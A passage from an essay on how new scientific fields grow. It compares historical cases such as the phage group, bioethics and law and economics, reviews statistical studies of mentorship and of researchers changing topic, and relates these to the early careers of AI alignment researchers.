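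The field grew quickly after that. Eight people came to the first phage meeting in 1947, and hundreds attended the later ones. Caltech gave Delbrück a professorship, and Edgar and Wood recall in *Genetics and Development at the Threshold of Life* that many leading molecular biologists were graduate students or postdoctoral fellows in his group there. The summer course also continued beyond its original subject. *Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory Courses in Phage and Bacterial Genetics* (Maloy, 2024) credits it and its successors with spreading new experimental methods to laboratories around the world, partly through printed manuals. Cold Spring Harbor now runs 30 advanced courses, and in 2013 it added one in synthetic biology, another young field, according to *Ten Years of the Synthetic Biology Summer Course*.

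The group's independence also made it slow to accept that genes are made of DNA. In 1943 Delbrück saw a letter in which the bacteriologist Oswald Avery cautiously suggested that they might be. Avery and his colleagues published good evidence the next year, but the phage researchers gave it little weight until 1952, when Alfred Hershey, a member of the group, reached the same conclusion with Martha Chase in an experiment that Hayes considers less rigorous. The researchers had respectable reasons for doubt, including a general belief that DNA was too simple a molecule to carry much information. Hayes thinks the main reason was that Avery's finding looked like a problem in biochemistry, and Luria later admitted that he and Delbrück had not been thinking biochemically. Delbrück was also wrong about the idea that had brought him into biology. As late as 1949 he thought that replication might be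 beyond the reach of atomic physics, but four years later the structure of DNA suggested a straightforward physical mechanism. His experiments were still useful because they did not depend on Bohr being right.

Established biologists mostly ignored the newcomers at first. In the 1940s the physicist Erwin Schrödinger restated Delbrück's ideas about the gene in a popular book, *What Is Life?*. According to a Caltech article, few biologists took notice, but several excellent physicists read it and later moved into phage research. Relations with biochemists were more strained. *Chromosome replication, cell growth, division and shape* describes Delbrück's followers and the biochemists around Arthur Kornberg as two groups that hardly exchanged information. One biochemist called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence", as Olby (1990) recounts in *The Molecular Revolution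 in Biology*. In 1968 a British working group asked for more money for molecular biology, which outraged some members of the Biochemical Society. The society's official reply was friendlier, welcoming the money and saying that molecular biology was part of biochemistry.

Biochemists could absorb molecular biology partly because it had never fully separated from biochemistry. When Olby wrote, molecular biology had no societies or international congresses of its own, and a publisher had come up with the idea for its main journal. The field had changed biology without many of the institutions that sociologists look for in a new discipline.

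Mullins used the phage group to build a general model of how a specialty grows. Harvey describes four stages:

1. Paradigm group: two or more established scientists come to see a problem in the same new way, although they may not know each other.
2. Network: scientists in pairs and threes discuss their work regularly, collaborate and begin to recruit. Without a research success, the process stops here.
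3. Cluster: members think of themselves as a group and outsiders recognise it. Usually at least three PhDs and some graduate students work together at one institution or a few.
4. Specialty: the field has a regular way of training people and hiring them for positions of its own. Members spread out, and some of the community spirit goes.

MIRI in 2016 had most features of a cluster, but it lacked a university's supply of graduate students. Mullins's model cannot predict whether such a group will go further, because he thought most groups fail. Harvey also objects that historians identified the phage group only in hindsight. Delbrück said that it "wasn't much of a group", just people who told each other what they were doing. More than 40% of its members were physicists, turnover was high, and even most of the earliest members did not stay. Harvey adds that Mullins made the group's growth look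 natural, although Delbrück and his allies had planned much of it, and that Mullins did not try to explain how researchers get funding.

### Bioethics

For decades American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. From the 1960s, new procedures such as heart transplants raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. So did scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated. Theologians and philosophers began to study these questions full time and call themselves bioethicists. They had no experience treating patients, but they brought methods of moral argument from their own fields.

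The historian Robert Baker, whom Muehlhauser quotes, thinks they succeeded because doctors had left a gap. From 1903 until the 1970s the American Medical Association let each doctor interpret its ethical principles according to conscience, so it had no authoritative answers when the public began asking for them. Baker points out that the same technologies reached Europe, but medical societies there had kept control of medical ethics, and bioethicists gained much less influence. The Royal Dutch Medical Association, for example, negotiated euthanasia practices with the legal authorities without involving bioethicists in any major decision. New technology alone therefore can't explain their success in America. The comparison doesn't prove that the gap was the cause, because Europe and America also differ in their courts and in how they pay for medicine. But none of the other four cases has even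 an imperfect comparison like this one.

Most of the early work took place at new centres. The Hastings Center opened in 1969 with money from the Rockefeller Foundation, the National Endowment for the Humanities and individual donors. It hired researchers, invited visiting scholars and started what became the field's leading journal. In 1971 the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown University, and within three years the institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Muehlhauser estimates that funding for the field totalled $10–20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. He believes the field would have grown much more slowly without this money, but says this is hard to know.

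The newcomers then trained the profession they had displaced. In a 1972 survey of 102 American medical schools, none of the 94 that replied required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools did. Publishers had produced no textbooks for the subject because hardly any school had required it, so teachers turned to *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, by two early members of the Georgetown institute. Later doctors therefore learned to discuss ethics in terms that bioethicists had chosen. Hospitals changed even faster. In a 1983 survey, only 4.3% of large hospitals had an ethics committee. By 1985, after a presidential commission had recommended these committees, 60% of hospitals had one.

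Many doctors resented this because they thought that ethical questions in medicine required medical knowledge, and they found the bioethicists too cautious about new treatments. But government commissions and courts wanted advice in the 1970s and 1980s, and the bioethicists had already done the work. This supports Kuhn's point that a practical field can get courses and jobs before its members agree on the answers. It also means that the medical-school figures measure influence, not the quality of the advice. Muehlhauser notes that people still debate whether the change was for the better.

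### Law and economics

Law and economics uses economic reasoning to study legal rules, for example by asking how a rule changes what people do. It began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly through scholars with ties to the free-market economist Friedrich Hayek. Henry Manne, a law professor with a degree in economics, did the most to spread it. Gindis and Medema (2026) argue in *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines* that his summer school in economics for law professors prepared the ground for the field's growth. They date the school to 1971, when the subject was only starting to spread beyond Chicago and Yale. By the late 1980s, law and economics was an established part of American legal education.

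Manne shortened the wait for mentors by teaching people who were already law professors. A professor who learned some economics in the summer could use it in teaching that autumn, without a new degree or job. In the model of mentor growth, this raises s, the yearly inflow from outside. Manne also trained newcomers, which took longer. His Olin fellowships, named after the John M. Olin Foundation, put economics students through law school, and 16 of the 33 fellows went on to academic posts, mostly in law schools. One of them, Henry Butler, later directed the research centre that Manne had founded in Miami in 1974, according to George Mason University's *Henry N. Butler*. The fellows' higher success rate isn't comparable with the phage course's, because fellows got a whole professional degree and phage students got only part of a summer's training.

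Early entrants found the research surprisingly easy. Douglas Baird, a later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered a major law review accepting articles four days after he first had the idea for them. He joked that he got tenure for pointing out to bankruptcy scholars that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow. He said newcomers would spend six weeks on family law and then tell the experts that everything they said was wrong, and the experts would reply that they were only 80% wrong. Established law professors may not have enjoyed this, but they argued back in the same journals and did not try to keep the newcomers out.

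Manne raised much of the early money. The Olin Foundation learned about the subject from him and was its largest funder for decades. It began paying for programmes at leading law schools in the early 1980s, and between 1985 and 1989 Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt they needed one too. Stanford's began in 1987, according to the law school's page *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics*.

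Manne's course for judges is the only training scheme in the five cases whose effects researchers have measured statistically. Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026) report in *Ideas Have Consequences* that almost half of all federal judges took it between 1976 and 1999. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course, using published appeals-court opinions and a million criminal sentences. Judges of all backgrounds wanted to attend, and the organisers admitted them in order of application, so the timing probably had little to do with a judge's views. The researchers found that after the course, judges used more economic language, ruled against regulatory agencies more often and imposed more and longer criminal sentences. A short course can evidently change how established professionals work, but the study didn't test whether one can turn them into researchers.

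Manne was also meeting an existing demand. Gindis and Medema conclude that he would have failed if law schools had not wanted more social science in the curriculum, and if a rival movement that applied sociology to law had established itself there. Political sympathy helped too, since the subject leaned right and its main funders were conservatives. Muehlhauser makes a similar point about the wider free-market movement, whose policies promised to benefit companies and wealthy people who could afford to support it. He doubts that its methods would work as well for ideas without such backers.

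### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics is the practice of preserving people whom current medicine can no longer keep alive at very low temperatures, in the hope that future medicine will revive them. It began in the 1960s, but by the mid-2010s only about 250 people had been preserved. Molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that would build objects by bonding atoms precisely. The engineer Eric Drexler and a few others have promoted it since the mid-1980s. When the United States later set up its National Nanotechnology Initiative, the organisers largely left Drexler out and preferred more feasible work in chemistry and materials science. Both fields have survived mostly on philanthropy and have attracted few scientists.

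Muehlhauser noticed that their advocates shared two habits. They wrote for the public and sought press coverage before they had done much technical work. They also spoke dismissively of the nearest established sciences, cryobiology (the study of how cold affects living things) and chemistry, from which they could otherwise have recruited. The attention annoyed scientists in those fields, who thought it undeserved. Some of them also believed, wrongly, that the publicity had brought in a lot of money.

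According to Mike Darwin, cryobiologists called cryonicists frauds until the cryonicists threatened to sue. He says they also changed their professional societies' rules to keep cryonicists out, and passed over cryobiologists associated with cryonicists for promotion in those societies. They threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels, so cryonicists had to build their own. Darwin is himself a cryonicist, and Muehlhauser warns that his account may be biased.

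A simpler explanation is that the scientists doubted the central claims. If revival and atom-by-atom construction are impossible, or very far off, few scientists would have joined even if the advocates had been modest and polite. Muehlhauser accepts that this might fully explain the slow growth. The advocates may also have appealed to the public because experts had already dismissed them, leaving them little choice. Law and economics makes the advocates' own dismissiveness look less important, because Baird's colleagues told scholars in whole branches of law that they were wrong and still got tenure. But those colleagues had posts at good universities, and their readers could check the arguments straight away, whereas nobody can yet check whether a frozen patient will revive.

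This history clearly resembles MIRI's early years, and Muehlhauser was well placed to notice. MIRI also put public writing before technical work and met hostility from mainstream researchers. It had no experiment like Luria and Delbrück's that could settle the matter.

### Comparing the cases

| Field | First experts and their background | Who paid | How newcomers trained | How the establishment reacted |
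|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology (phage group) | Delbrück, from physics; Luria and Hershey, from microbiology | Mainly the Rockefeller Foundation | Summer course, then graduate and postdoctoral work | Little interest, then rivalry and absorption by biochemists |
| Bioethics | Theologians and philosophers | Foundations, donors and the National Endowment for the Humanities | Research centres, then medical-school courses | Doctors neglected the subject, then resented the newcomers |
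| Law and economics | Economists and law professors | Conservative foundations, especially Olin | Seminars for professors and judges; fellowships | Argued with the newcomers, then hired them |
| Cryonics | Enthusiasts outside mainstream cryobiology | Mostly philanthropists | No established academic route | Exclusion by cryobiologists |
| Molecular nanotechnology | Drexler and a small circle of advocates | Mostly philanthropists | No established academic route | Exclusion by chemists |

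Muehlhauser drew two main conclusions from his cases, some of which he did not write up. The first was that funders have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a young field, such as workshops, fellowships, courses, professorships and research centres, and that these often work. The second was that fields differ enormously in how actively funders direct the work and in where the money and growth come from. For instance, the John A. Hartford Foundation had granted $451 million to American geriatrics by 2012, whereas environmentalism grew mostly through small donors and a sudden rise in public concern.

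Bioethics was the only field he had studied fairly thoroughly, and he warned that even his account of it might be substantially wrong. His impressions of the other fields were even more likely to be wrong. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, which includes law and economics, so he relied mainly on one book about it by the political scientist Steven Teles. He was also very unsure whether publicity and rudeness had made any difference in cryonics and nanotechnology.

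His choice of cases also makes it hard to say how often the obvious methods work. He was especially interested in fields that philanthropists had deliberately tried to build, and he needed fields with published histories. Nobody is likely to have written the history of a fellowship scheme that produced nothing. Two of his cases, cryonics and nanotechnology, were not successes, but both made unusually doubtful claims, so they are little help in judging how often a sound idea fails for lack of good field-building.

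Five cases are too few to separate the possible causes, even if they had been selected more fairly. Molecular biology, bioethics, and law and economics all had founders trained in an older discipline, patient funders, and work that outsiders wanted or could easily test. Cryonics and nanotechnology were weaker on most of these points, and any one of the differences, or all of them together, might explain the outcome. However, bioethics grew although doctors resented it, so a new field does not always need the approval of people in neighbouring fields. Delbrück's example also shows that a founder can be wrong about the big idea and still train people who make important discoveries.

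Teles warned against copying the organisations that had worked for conservative lawyers, because they addressed problems specific to their time. He pointed out that judges and professors went to Manne's seminars because they found them intellectually exciting, and that the useful networks were a by-product. A funder who paid for a similar seminar in a field with less to teach might attract the same kinds of people but get very little research.

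## Statistical studies of mentors, newcomers and scientists who change topic

Histories cannot show how much a good mentor helps, because nobody knows how Delbrück's students would have done under someone else. Comparing the students of good and mediocre mentors doesn't show it either, because the most talented students tend to seek out the best supervisors and would probably have done well anyway. Economists have avoided this problem with natural experiments, which use an outside event, such as a death or a dismissal, in place of random assignment. Other researchers have searched the publication records of millions of scientists for patterns. Most of these studies measure success by citations.

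### What good mentors do for students

In April 1933 the new Nazi government passed a law expelling Jews and political opponents from the German civil service, to which most professors belonged. Waldinger (2010), in *Quality Matters*, used the law to study what happened to mathematics students. Universities dismissed 41 of the country's 224 mathematics professors, about 18%, in 1933 and 1934. Those 41 had received 47% of the citations to all 224 professors' recent work. Göttingen lost 10 of its 17 professors, and David Hilbert, its most famous mathematician, told the Nazi minister of education that there was really no mathematics left there. The University of Berlin lost 5 of its 13, while Hamburg and Munich lost none.

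Waldinger scored each professor by the number of citations their 1925–32 articles in leading journals received over the following 50 years, and averaged the scores within each department. In ten departments the average rose after the dismissals, because the people who left had fewer citations than their colleagues. He then followed 690 people who earned a doctorate in mathematics at a German university between 1923 and 1938, some of them into the 1980s.

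The study compares how students' results changed at departments that lost good professors with how they changed at other departments. Anything that affected every German student in a given year, such as the regime's general policy towards universities, therefore doesn't distort the comparison. Most of the dismissed professors emigrated at once and could hardly supervise students from abroad. The government was also persecuting Jewish students, but excluding them from the analysis did not change the findings.

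Waldinger reports the effect of raising faculty quality by one standard deviation, a measure of how much departments typically differed:

| Outcome | Average for all students | Effect of one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Published the thesis in a leading journal | 24% | +13 points |
| Became a full professor | 19% | +10 points |
| Ever received a citation | 30% | +16 points |
| Lifetime citations | 11.2 | +6.3 |

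Each effect is a little more than half the average, which is very large for students who had already got into doctoral programmes in one of the world's strongest mathematical communities.

Good teaching of this kind could also make a field grow faster. In the model of mentor growth, suppose that each mentor trains two people a year and that 19% of trainees become mentors after four years. The field then grows by about 20% a year. If better mentors raise the share to 29%, growth rises to about 26%. This is only an illustration, because the number of professorships limits how many students can become professors, and one department's success may reduce another's.

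The same dismissals had surprisingly little effect on the professors who stayed. In *Peer effects in science* (2011), Waldinger studied physicists, chemists and mathematicians at German universities from 1925 to 1938, and found that even very good scientists had no effect on the productivity of colleagues in their own department. Another version of *Peer Effects in Science* adds that good co-authors made a large difference to professors. It suggests that the local department matters more to young researchers because they don't yet have a professional network outside their university.

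If this is right, gathering a new field's few experts in one place benefits the field mainly through the students who join them, and MIRI had no university to supply those students. A professor who takes up alignment probably needs suitable co-authors more than an expert in the same department. The comparison is imperfect because Waldinger's professors were working in fields they already knew, and a professor who changes field becomes partly a beginner again.

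Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi (2020) investigated what mentors pass on, which neither of the previous two studies shows. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* uses records of nearly 40,000 scientists in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics. It compares students whose mentors later won a scientific prize with students whose mentors had similar records at the time but never won. The future winners' students were more likely to do prizewinning work themselves and to enter the National Academy of Sciences. Because they trained before their mentors won, the prize's fame can't explain why they had learned more. The most successful students also worked on their own topics and wrote only a small share of their papers with their mentors.

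These students were not randomly assigned to their mentors, so the future winners may have attracted better students in ways the records don't capture. But the finding is encouraging for a young field. If mentors pass on general research skill more than knowledge of a topic, someone from machine learning could teach that skill to a newcomer in alignment. Students could also benefit from a mentor who turned out to be wrong about which problems mattered, as Delbrück's students did.

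Students also benefit from their mentors' reputations. Betancourt, Jochem and Otner theorise in *Standing on the shoulders of giants* that a star's status makes people less uncertain about the quality of a collaboration and so brings it more recognition. This fits the experiment in which reviewers judged a finance paper much more favourably when the only author's name they saw was a Nobel laureate's. The first researchers in a field can benefit only from the reputations of people outside it, which may mean little to those who judge the work.

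### When a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth triumphs because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea in biomedical research. Of the 12,935 elite life scientists on its list, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at a median age of 61.

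Azoulay and colleagues then defined the areas in which each star had worked. They took the papers from the star's last five years on which the star was the last author, the position that biologists reserve for the head of the laboratory. For each paper, an algorithm from the National Library of Medicine used keywords, titles and abstracts to find other articles on similar topics, ignoring who had cited or worked with whom. This produced 3,076 small research areas, with an average of about 76 articles each when the star died. The researchers matched these with 31,142 areas built around similar papers by stars who were still alive, and compared how publishing changed in the two groups.

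After a star died, former co-authors published 20.7% less in the star's area than expected from the matched areas, while people who had never written with the star published 8.6% more. Total output rose by about 5%, although the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The outsiders' output kept growing and within five years had fully offset the co-authors' decline. Grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, shifted in a similar way. The outsiders published more whether the star had died suddenly or after a long illness, which would have given the star time to choose a successor.

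The increase consisted almost entirely of papers that went on to be well cited:

| Citation rank among all papers of the same year | Change in outsiders' papers |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1% | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

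Most of the newcomers had published little or nothing in the area while the star was alive, although many were experienced scientists. They worked on the area's usual questions but drew on more recent work, much of it from outside the area. They did not publish more overall, so their papers in the area replaced papers they would have written on other topics. Science as a whole may therefore have gained less than the areas did.

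In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 stars sat on an NIH funding panel and another three edited journals, so control of money and journals doesn't explain why outsiders stayed away. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. The number of papers by outsiders rose by 13% after the deaths of stars in the more cited half of the sample, and by only about 4% after the deaths of the others.

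Some barriers to outsiders remained after the star died. In the areas of the more cited stars, the number of papers by outsiders rose by 22% where existing articles covered a loose range of subjects, but by 7% where they closely resembled one another. The rise was 14% where co-authors seldom formed closed circles and 7% where they often did. Outsiders also did less well where the star's co-authors had sat on funding panels or received a large share of the area's grants. Azoulay and colleagues treat these patterns as suggestive because the differences between tight-knit and looser areas were not statistically significant.

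This study's results seem to conflict with Waldinger's because the two studies measured different people. Waldinger found that losing leading scientists harmed the young mathematicians they would have trained, while Azoulay found that it brought good new work into biomedicine. Senior scientists help their students and collaborators, but they can also put off everyone else without meaning to. Azoulay's results contain both effects, since the drop among former co-authors suggests how much the stars had been helping them.

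Early alignment had no famous professor whom outsiders might fear to challenge, but it did have a small group who knew one another well, and some academics found that group insular. If the pattern from biomedicine is real, a closed circle can discourage newcomers even when nobody dominates it. Clear leaders could train students, but they might also make alignment less attractive to a professor with a different approach.

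### Young researchers and new ideas

Planck's remark also implies that older scientists resist new ideas. Azoulay and colleagues note that previous tests had found little support for this for revolutionary theories. Age does seem to matter for the smaller innovations that make up most of science. Packalen and Bhattacharya (2019), in *Age and the Trying Out of New Ideas*, analysed the text of 20 million biomedical articles and found that papers by younger researchers were more likely to build on new ideas.

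According to The EDU Ledger's *Less Established Researchers More Prone to Try Out New Ideas*, researchers identified new ideas by searching MEDLINE abstracts for terms that had not appeared before, such as "polymerase chain reaction" (a way of copying DNA). MEDLINE is a database of life-science articles going back to 1946. For papers published between 1980 and 2008, they counted the years since each author's first publication. Authors were most likely to try out a new idea in the few years after their first paper.

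Papers with a young first author and a more experienced last author were more likely to try out newer ideas than those from any other kind of team. In biomedicine, the first author is usually a junior researcher who does the work, and the last author a senior one who runs the laboratory. Packalen and Bhattacharya conclude that funding young researchers is important, but their result equally supports giving those researchers senior partners.

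Experience here means years since a first publication on any topic. The senior author need not have been an expert on the new idea, and often couldn't have been, because the idea had only just appeared. The finding is therefore especially relevant to a field without experts, since a senior machine-learning researcher with no background in alignment might be able to help in the same way, by providing judgement about experiments or just the money to run them. But we can't tell from the study which of these the senior authors provided. Its measure is also limited to whether a paper used a new term, and a paper can use a fashionable term without contributing anything.

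### Citations to a field's first papers

Newman attributes the citation advantage of early papers to authors' feeling that they have to cite something. When a field has only a few papers, they cite those. The lead then grows because, in the model behind his formula, the chance that a new paper cites an old one is proportional to the old paper's citation count plus the constant r. With the value of r for network research, a paper with 20 citations is about four times as likely to get the next one as a paper with none.

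Newman (2013), in *Prediction of highly cited papers*, returned to the network papers after five years. The two earliest major papers, from 1998 and 1999, had each roughly tripled their citations, to nearly 8,000. The 50 papers with the most citations in 2008 had gained a median of 376 more, compared with 10 for the whole set, so their early lead lasted.

But Newman had also scored each paper by how many standard deviations its citations were above the average for papers published at about the same time. The 50 best papers by this measure gained a median of 238 citations over the five years, whereas random groups of 50 that began with the same total gained about 16. One of the 50, a 2006 paper on the evolution of cooperation, went from 63 citations to 437. Readers evidently notice good later papers, even if the earliest ones keep most of the citations.

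*Simon's fundamental rich-get-richer model entails a dominant first-mover advantage* (2016) predicts that a field's first paper will receive disproportionately many citations. In research on "scale-free" networks, where a few points have far more links than the rest, the founding paper had 9.78 times as many citations as the trend among 692 later papers would suggest, close to the model's prediction of about 9.5. The model applies only to a field that starts from a single paper, and alignment had several starting points.

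Citation counts are a poor guide to who would make a good mentor in a young field. Waldinger could use them to rank professors because German mathematics was old, and nobody in 1925 gained many citations just by entering the field early. In alignment, a widely cited early author may have been an excellent researcher or may just have published when there was little else to cite. A funder looking for supervisors would learn more by comparing the citation counts of papers from the same year, as Newman did.

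### The cost of changing topic

Established researchers who take up a new subject are likely to lose something by the move. Hill, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology*, estimated how much, using about 26 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They measured the distance between a new paper and its author's earlier work by comparing the journals that each one cites. Let R₀ be the list of how many times the author's papers of the previous three years cited each journal, and R₁ the same list for the new paper. The distance, which they call the pivot, is

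Φ = 1 − (R₁ · R₀) / (|R₁| |R₀|)

A new paper that cites the same journals as the author's recent papers, in the same proportions, scores 0, and one that cites only journals new to the author scores 1. For example, if an author's recent papers cited journal A 30 times and journal B 40 times, a new paper that cites B three times and journal C four times scores 1 − 120/250, or 0.52.

Hill and colleagues counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Of the papers with the smallest pivots, 7.4% were hits, against 2.2% of those with the largest. This gap could partly arise because weaker researchers change topic more, so they also compared papers by the same person. A researcher's smallest pivots were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of that person's work, and the largest were 1.8 points less likely. These differences are big because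 only 5% of papers overall are hits. Larger pivots did worse in 93% of the 154 fields studied, and the gap has widened over the past five decades.

Researchers who pivot may face a penalty partly because they lose an audience that knows them, but that doesn't seem to be the only reason. When they pivoted but still published in the same journal, the penalty shrank by only about 28%. Researchers early in their careers, who have less reputation to lose, also faced nearly the full penalty.

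Lack of knowledge seems a better explanation. Papers with large pivots were more likely than others to combine sources that rarely appear together, but they made less use of the combinations that specialists rely on. Their authors had new ideas but lacked the background. Newcomers to a field without mentors face much the same difficulty, except that when scientists move into an established field, the background already exists and someone could teach it to them.

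To test whether changing topic causes the loss, Hill and colleagues studied researchers whom outside events had pushed to move. They followed researchers who had cited one of 13,456 papers before it was retracted, and compared them with researchers who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected group moved further from their earlier work, by 0.025 on the scale from 0 to 1, and their hit rate fell by 0.4 points. Those who had cited the retracted paper repeatedly moved by 0.037 and lost 0.7 points.

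These losses look too large for the size of the moves. For the same person, the difference between the smallest and largest pivots is about four points, so a move of 0.025 should lead to a loss of around a tenth of a point. Perhaps people do worse when forced to move than when they choose to. Or the retractions may have hurt them in other ways, for example by discrediting their old topic. The experiment supports the idea that people do worse after moving, but it probably overstates the effect.

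Early COVID-19 research is the closest parallel to the beginning of alignment research, because nobody was an expert on the disease at the start of 2020. By May, 4.5% of all new scientific papers were about it, and every field contributed some. The median pivot of a COVID-19 paper was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year. It was too early to count citations, so Hill and colleagues rated the papers by how often their journals had published hits in the past.

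COVID-19 papers appeared in much better journals than other papers, as expected given the worldwide demand for results. But authors who had moved furthest from their earlier work still did worst. The 45% of COVID-19 papers with the largest pivots appeared, on average, in weaker journals than papers on other subjects whose authors had pivoted by the median amount or less. The authors had tried to make up for what they didn't know by working with new people, in teams about 28% larger than usual for their fields. Larger teams and new co-authors were both associated with better results, but the penalty for large pivots persisted in every kind of team.

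A computer scientist who moved into alignment in 2014 would presumably have faced a similar penalty, without a worldwide demand for the results to offset it. The size of the penalty depended partly on how the field described itself. By Hill and colleagues' measure, machine-learning researchers who took up a problem from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* might hardly have moved, since the work drew on literature they already cited, whereas taking up MIRI's mathematical agenda would have been a much larger pivot. This is another reason, besides its wording and the chance to run experiments, that *Concrete Problems* appealed to people in machine learning.

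Outsiders' papers in Azoulay's study were unusually likely to be highly cited, which is easier to reconcile with the other finding than it looks. An area with 76 articles is tiny, so a biologist can be new to it while still citing familiar journals. That biologist would be an outsider in Azoulay's study but would have barely moved by the other study's measure. The outsiders also chose which areas to enter and when, presumably because they thought they had something to offer.

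*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied how biomedical scientists responded when the NIH invited applications on specified topics, and found that it took a substantial amount of money to make a scientist change direction even slightly. But these grants also attracted more productive scientists, a benefit that may have outweighed the extra cost.

If computer scientists are as reluctant to move, the Future of Life Institute's 37 awards, which averaged about $190,000, can't have led many of them to change topic. The awards probably went mostly to researchers who were already interested in the subject or whose work was already close to it. They could still have been useful, because someone who wants to change topic may be unable to do so on existing grants. In 2020, the further researchers had moved from their earlier work, the less likely their papers were to acknowledge a grant.

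### Applying the results to a field that never had seniors

None of these studies includes a field without senior researchers, so applying them to early alignment means extrapolating. Waldinger compared stronger faculties with weaker ones. Even after the dismissals, Göttingen had seven mathematics professors, and its students still had a long tradition of solved problems to learn from and examiners who could recognise a correct proof. If a weaker faculty did so much harm, having no faculty would presumably do more, but the study doesn't show how much more. Nor does it show that any mentor is better than none. A little-cited mathematician in 1935 still knew a great deal of correct mathematics, whereas an early alignment mentor might have been mistaken about what the subject was.

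The study of scientists' deaths is a less reliable guide. Outsiders who entered a research area after its leader died could still draw on the leader's methods and former students. In a field that has never had a leader, outsiders would have nobody to defer to but also very little to draw on. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that keeping people out may even help a new field. It could let researchers build on shared assumptions and methods, much as Kuhn thought a paradigm does. The prospect of controlling a field might also encourage people to risk starting one. Their data came from mature areas, so they could not test either idea and declined to make policy recommendations.

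The pivot penalty is harder to apply because it compares people who move with people who stay, and at the start of a field nobody has stayed. The COVID-19 results suggest that distance from relevant knowledge still matters then. The best early recruits would therefore be those whose work is closest to the new subject, but a founder has to guess which work that will be. Immunologists were an obvious choice in 2020. In 2005, a founder could reasonably have judged logicians or decision theorists to be closest to alignment, but the success of deep learning later made machine-learning researchers look like the better choice.

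Hill and colleagues suggest that organisations facing a new subject should hire people who already know it instead of expecting their staff to switch. At the start of a field there is nobody to hire, so their advice to funders is more useful. They recommend supporting people in a wide range of subjects before anyone knows which ones will matter, because scientists adapt slowly, just as investors spread their money to reduce risk. On this reasoning, a few million dollars for MIRI was a sensible bet even if its early papers were unimpressive. It would also have justified grants to many other small groups working on unpopular problems, most of which would never have become important.

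## What the first alignment researchers report about their choices

Early alignment researchers have described their careers mostly in podcast interviews and in advice to people who wanted to enter the field. Most worked alone or at a small nonprofit, did a doctorate under a supervisor from another specialty, or started in mainstream machine learning and moved to alignment later.

The main weakness of this evidence is that people who tried alignment research and left rarely write about it. Many of those who stayed also had a reason to sound encouraging. Jan Leike was recruiting for DeepMind when he gave career advice in 2018, and David Krueger argued for academic careers in 2021 just after getting an academic job. Their accounts of their mistakes are probably more reliable than their advice, since they had nothing to gain by admitting mistakes.

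### Working alone or at a small nonprofit

Until the mid-2010s this was almost the only way to do alignment research full time, and some theorists still prefer it. *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* (2022), a guide Charlie Rogers-Smith wrote partly from advice by Rohin Shah and other researchers, describes theoretical alignment researchers as a mix of academics, MIRI staff, a few people at companies, and independent researchers living on grants. Its example of an independent researcher is John Wentworth, who works on natural abstractions, the hypothesis that very different minds will settle on many of the same concepts. He needed a funder's approval for this work, but not a supervisor's.

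The drawback is that nobody has the authority to say whether such work is good. Rogers-Smith gave natural abstractions as an example of conceptual research. A year later, in *AGI safety career advice* (May 2023), Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, put it on a short list of research he thought many newcomers overrated. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people can.) The list also included an approach that Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, defends in a well-known book, so university researchers face this kind of disagreement too. But a student of Russell's would still get a degree, whatever Ngo thought of the topic, while an independent researcher whose project fails has little to show for it.

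Leike told Wiblin and Harris (2018), in *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*, that people who try to become independent AI safety researchers early on tend not to be very successful. He gave no figures, and because he was looking for people with doctorates, he may not have seen the best independent researchers. Ngo was a little more hopeful. He thought people could occasionally do great work without a mentor, and advised anyone who wanted to try to choose research that quickly shows whether an idea works. According to a passage in Rogers-Smith's guide that was adapted from Shah, ten people without PhDs were leading research and clearly deserved funding in April 2022. The guide adds that several of them might have done much better work five years later if they had taken a PhD first.

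A small nonprofit can at least provide colleagues and a salary, and it is much easier to start one after building a reputation elsewhere. Paul Christiano had a doctorate in learning theory and had worked at OpenAI for four years when he founded the Alignment Research Center in 2021. He told TIME in 2023 that he left OpenAI mainly to return to theory, which he was best at. His centre was soon testing models for OpenAI and Anthropic. Christiano thought the companies would have wanted such tests anyway, but said his good relationships with people there made the arrangement particularly easy. MIRI's first researchers had no such relationships, and could get support mostly from people who already shared their concerns.

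### A doctorate in another specialty

Leike became interested in AGI and its risks around 2012 by reading about them online. He was doing a master's degree in Germany and working on software verification, which uses mathematics to check that programs do what they should. It was not yet clear what kind of AI would succeed, so nobody could tell him which to study. He chose a theory general enough to apply to any kind, and moved to Australia to do a doctorate with its inventor, Marcus Hutter.

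The theory, called AIXI, describes an ideal reinforcement learning agent, one that acts, receives rewards and tries to collect as many as it can. The agent considers every computer program that could be generating what it sees and gives each one a weight. From all the sequences of actions open to it, it then picks the one with the best predicted rewards. Nobody can build such an agent, because it would have to run infinitely many programs, but researchers can prove theorems about it. Leike proved that AIXI is not optimal in any objective sense, because its behaviour depends on the theoretical computer used to define it. He also worked with MIRI on agents that have to predict other agents like themselves.

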